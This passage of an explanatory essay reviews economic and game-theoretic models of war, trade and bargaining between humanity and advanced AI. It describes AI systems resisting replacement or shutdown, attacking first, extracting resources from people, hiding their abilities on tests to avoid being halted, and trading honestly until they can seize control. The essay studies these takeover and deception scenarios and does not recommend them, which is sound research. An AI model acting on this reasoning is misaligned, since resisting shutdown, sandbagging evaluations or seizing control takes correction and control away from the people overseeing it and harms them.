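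Saklakov finds that peace between people and an AI is stable only if the AI would do worse by fighting than by keeping the peace, and people can tell that it would. If the AI would do at least as well by fighting, people who know this will try to shut it down before it attacks.

### Why both sides might fight anyway

Barnett's exchange with another writer, Wei Dai, partly inspired *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a paper by the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025). Goldstein starts from a standard model in which two sides dispute a fixed amount of resources and a war would destroy some of them. If each side has an even chance of winning and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each can expect half of the remaining 80 per cent, or 40 per cent of the original total. Both would prefer any division that gave each side more than 40 per cent, such as an equal split.

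The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each believes it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects 56 per cent from a war, and no division can give both sides that much. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs would be unusually likely to disagree. Scores on AI tests don't translate into chances of military victory, nobody has fought such a war before, and humans and AIs may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Many people may also assume that an AI could never be more than an obedient tool, and so see no need to bargain with it.

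A deal can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Similarly, people might attack an AI before it improved further, because they could not trust it to honour a bargain once it was stronger. An AI that foresaw this might attack first. Some compromises, such as letting an AI improve itself a little or having it accept an off switch, would leave one side weaker in the next dispute.

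Once a war had started, it might be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each side has cities to lose. An AI might have no civilians or cities to lose, and its data centres might be in human cities.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, slowing the growth of those abilities, trading more with AIs and perhaps giving them a territory such as Antarctica. Its border would give both sides a clear line not to cross. The territory would also give the AIs a protected place for servers and factories, which Karnofsky thought they would need to win.

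The analysis applies to AI of roughly human ability. Goldstein accepts that it fails when one side is vastly stronger, because that side would lose almost nothing by fighting.

### Property and contracts for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think current law makes conflict more likely. An AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI shared 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company would want to replace it with one that shared 80 per cent, and the AI would have reason to resist. Its resistance would give the company and the government more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

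Threatening the AI with legal penalties would add little, because it already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be shut down looks more promising, and in Saklakov's model a lower risk of shutdown greatly reduces the AI's reason to fight. But Salib and Goldstein point out that people could not prove they would keep respecting this right as the AI grew more capable. The right would also benefit the AI only at people's expense.

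They would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts can enforce ordinary trades, such as an AI supplying a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use on its own goals. Each trade would leave both sides a little better off, and a war would end all future trades, so the more trade the two sides expected, the more they would lose by fighting.

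The same rights would let an AI buy land, servers and factories, and so help it stop needing human customers or suppliers. Salib and Goldstein exclude AIs strong enough to overpower humanity reliably, which "may simply not need anything from humans". They expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable to AIs, even some superintelligent ones, for longer than many people think. But the gain from such trade could be so small that it would do little to discourage a war.

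### Thompson's model of a predatory AI

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) makes the less hopeful assumptions that the AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants to acquire resources. In Thompson's example, it makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

At first, people can punish theft, for instance by limiting the AI's electricity. The AI buys its zinc as long as it expects to be punished for stealing it. But people will punish the AI only if doing so hurts them less than tolerating the theft, so it may get away with small thefts.

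Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. If the AI takes everything, they leave, and it gets less from then on. A patient AI takes only part of what they produce, so that they stay.

People may have no rival AI to move to, because there is only one AI or because the AIs are working together. Thompson argues that the AI would still have an interest in their output, much as a secure dictator has an interest in a country's economy. Suppose taking everything brings the AI 100 units of zinc this year but only 10 in each later year, because people no longer have much reason to mine. A tax would bring 40 units every year. The AI does better with the tax if it values next year's zinc at more than two thirds of this year's.

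In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI can steal only once, so it has no reason to protect later output. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves little to steal. The AI may then pay in advance for zinc they have not yet mined. Thompson takes this idea from research on bandits in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. An AI too impatient to wait for delivery would ignore people and leave them at subsistence level.

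Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions to hold at once:

- people cannot credibly punish the AI;
- they cannot escape to a rival AI; and
- the AI is myopic, meaning that it cares little about the future.

The worst outcome here is that the AI takes everything, so avoiding it is a low standard. People who pay the tax get nothing in return. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave them, giving them food, health care and education only to the extent that this raises their output.

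Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because backups could let it last indefinitely. Yet developers often replace their models after a few months, and an AI that expected to be replaced might have little reason to wait unless it cared about its successors' goals. Thompson also warns that designing AIs to be short-sighted could make them more destructive. Saklakov's model suggests the opposite, because a patient AI has more to gain by removing the threat of shutdown. Both could be right if patience leads an AI to seize control while people can still switch it off, and then to keep them productive once they can't.

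### Mohseni's model of bargaining

Mohseni asks whether people would be at least as well off as they were before AI, which is a much higher standard than escaping total confiscation. Humans and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The model uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The human share of resources, with the AI getting 1 − x |
| κ | The AI's capability, meaning how much it achieves towards its goal per unit of resources |
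| θ | The AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human cooperation |
| x̄ | The share needed to sustain human labour and institutions |
| s | How productive resources are in human hands, with 1 as the level before AI |
| x_h | The share that makes humans as well off as before AI |
| γ | The cost of conflict to the AI, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources |
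| δ | The cost of conflict to humans, as a fraction of their welfare before AI |
| p | The AI's bargaining power, between 0 and 1 |
| α | The AI's alignment, meaning the weight it gives to human welfare instead of its own goal |

Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources people hold and s is how productive those resources are for them compared with before AI. Before AI, people had all the resources at ordinary productivity, so s and x were both 1. To be as well off now, they need sx to equal 1 again, so the share they need, x_h, is 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for people, they need a 10 per cent share.

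Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all (α = 0), conflict would cost it nothing (γ = 0), and sustaining human institutions takes 20 per cent of resources (x̄ = 0.2). Then:

1. If the AI takes everything, it loses human cooperation and produces θκ.
2. If it leaves people a share x of at least 20 per cent, it produces κ(1 − x).
3. It gains from the deal only if κ(1 − x) is greater than θκ, which means that x must be less than 1 − θ.
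4. Since x has to be at least 20 per cent, exchange can work only while θ is below 80 per cent.

At 70 per cent independence, the AI would produce 70 per cent of its maximum output alone, but could produce 75 per cent by leaving people a quarter of the resources. At 85 per cent independence, even the smallest workable share would reduce its output from 85 to 80 per cent of the maximum. Capability cancels out of the calculation, so whether the AI gains from sharing depends on how much it needs people, however capable it is.

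An AI that needs people may still offer them poor terms. Suppose human institutions could run on 5 per cent of resources instead of 20. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power might then offer only 5 per cent, leaving people with about 62 per cent of their earlier welfare. They would accept if a conflict would leave them with even less, so a peaceful deal can make people worse off than if AI had never existed. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. Even without alignment, a deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62 per cent of them, but the predicted agreement benefited both in only 37 per cent, because of the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts.

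### When the AI no longer needs people

At full independence (θ = 1), every unit of resources that people keep is a loss to an AI that doesn't care about them. People can then stay as well off as before only by threatening it with conflict. In the example, they need 10 per cent of resources, so the AI would have to lose more than 10 per cent of its potential output in a conflict.

Suppose an AI could produce 100 units of output with all the resources, but people could destroy 15 of those units in a conflict. The AI would rather leave people 12 per cent of the resources and produce 88 units than fight and end up with 85. If its potential output grew to 1,000 units and people could still destroy 15, a conflict would reduce its output by only 1.5 per cent. It would then fight rather than leave people 10 per cent of the resources.

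Growth could also help people, since they would need a smaller share if their own resources became more productive. If that productivity rose from 10 to 100 times its earlier level, people would need only 1 per cent, and the threat of losing 1.5 per cent would again be enough. Mohseni doubts that this could go on indefinitely, because technology can reduce how much land, food and energy people need, but only up to a point.

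An AI that cared about people might share without being threatened. How much it would have to care depends on what else it wants. In the same example, with full independence and no cost of conflict, α would have to be above about 0.94 if κ was 100, and above 0.99 if κ was 1,000. The exact values depend on how one measures human welfare against the AI's goal. The threshold rises with κ because Mohseni assumes *insatiable goals*, so each extra unit of resources becomes more valuable to the AI as it grows more capable. An AI that could get all the paperclips it wanted from a small part of the world's resources could care much less about people and still leave them the rest.

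Barnett's argument is also strongest here. If an independent AI can get what it wants without touching anything people have, people lose nothing when bargaining fails (δ = 0). Mohseni agrees, but adds that an AI could harm people without a war by outbidding them for land and energy.

### Why Thompson and Mohseni disagree

The two models differ mainly on whether an AI would always want what people produce. In Thompson's example, stealing all the zinc hurts the AI later because people then mine less. Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why the AI would still want people to mine, since it might have better uses for its computing power. In Mohseni's model, the AI may eventually be able to do everything that people do for it.

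A small change to the zinc example makes Thompson's result look like Mohseni's. Suppose the AI seizes the mines as well as the zinc, and its own machines then produce 50 units a year instead of the 10 it would get from discouraged miners. A tax still brings in 40 a year. Seizing the mines would then give the AI more zinc than taxing, both this year and in every later year, so it would seize them however patient it was. Patience protects people only if they produce more for the AI than it could produce with the same resources.

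The other protections depend on the same assumption. People can escape to a rival AI if the rival wants their work, but Mohseni finds that competition between AIs can raise the human share only to 1 − θ, which falls to zero as the AIs become independent. If people refuse to produce, that puts no pressure on an AI that doesn't need what they make. Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI and suggests that people could pay it to limit the harm it causes, such as pollution, but they would still need to have something it wanted.

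Thompson's model therefore applies best while AI needs human labour, as it does now, and Mohseni's describes what could happen as that need disappears. Success also means something different in each model. A population that survives under heavy taxation avoids Thompson's worst outcome, but it may be much poorer than people were before AI.

Both models mostly treat humanity as a single party, which may make its position look better than it is. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they may undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. In one of Mohseni's calculations, an elite making up 5 per cent of the population controls the chips and other inputs the AI depends on. Its members stay better off than before AI until the AI is about 92 per cent independent. Everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict, and they need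 the AI to care about them much earlier.

### Making promises early enough

People who expected worse terms later could halt AI development while they still could. Mohseni shows that halting might leave both sides worse off than continuing under a fair agreement. A binding promise from the AI would solve the problem, but it would have to hold even after the AI could outthink whoever enforced it. People are therefore most likely to get a reliable commitment while the AI still needs them.

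They might not know when that time was running out. Mohseni finds that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI would gain by hiding its ability whenever it gave up little by hiding and the hiding was hard enough to detect. Even an aligned AI might do this if it valued being allowed to continue. This complicates Goldstein's proposal to prevent war by measuring AI abilities better, because the AI would have a reason to do badly on the tests.

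A long record of peaceful trade also would not prove that an AI would never seize control. Saklakov's AI gains nothing by waiting, because its chance of winning and the losses from fighting never change. But a real AI might become more independent every year, so one like Bostrom's deceptive AI could trade honestly until it was able to seize control.
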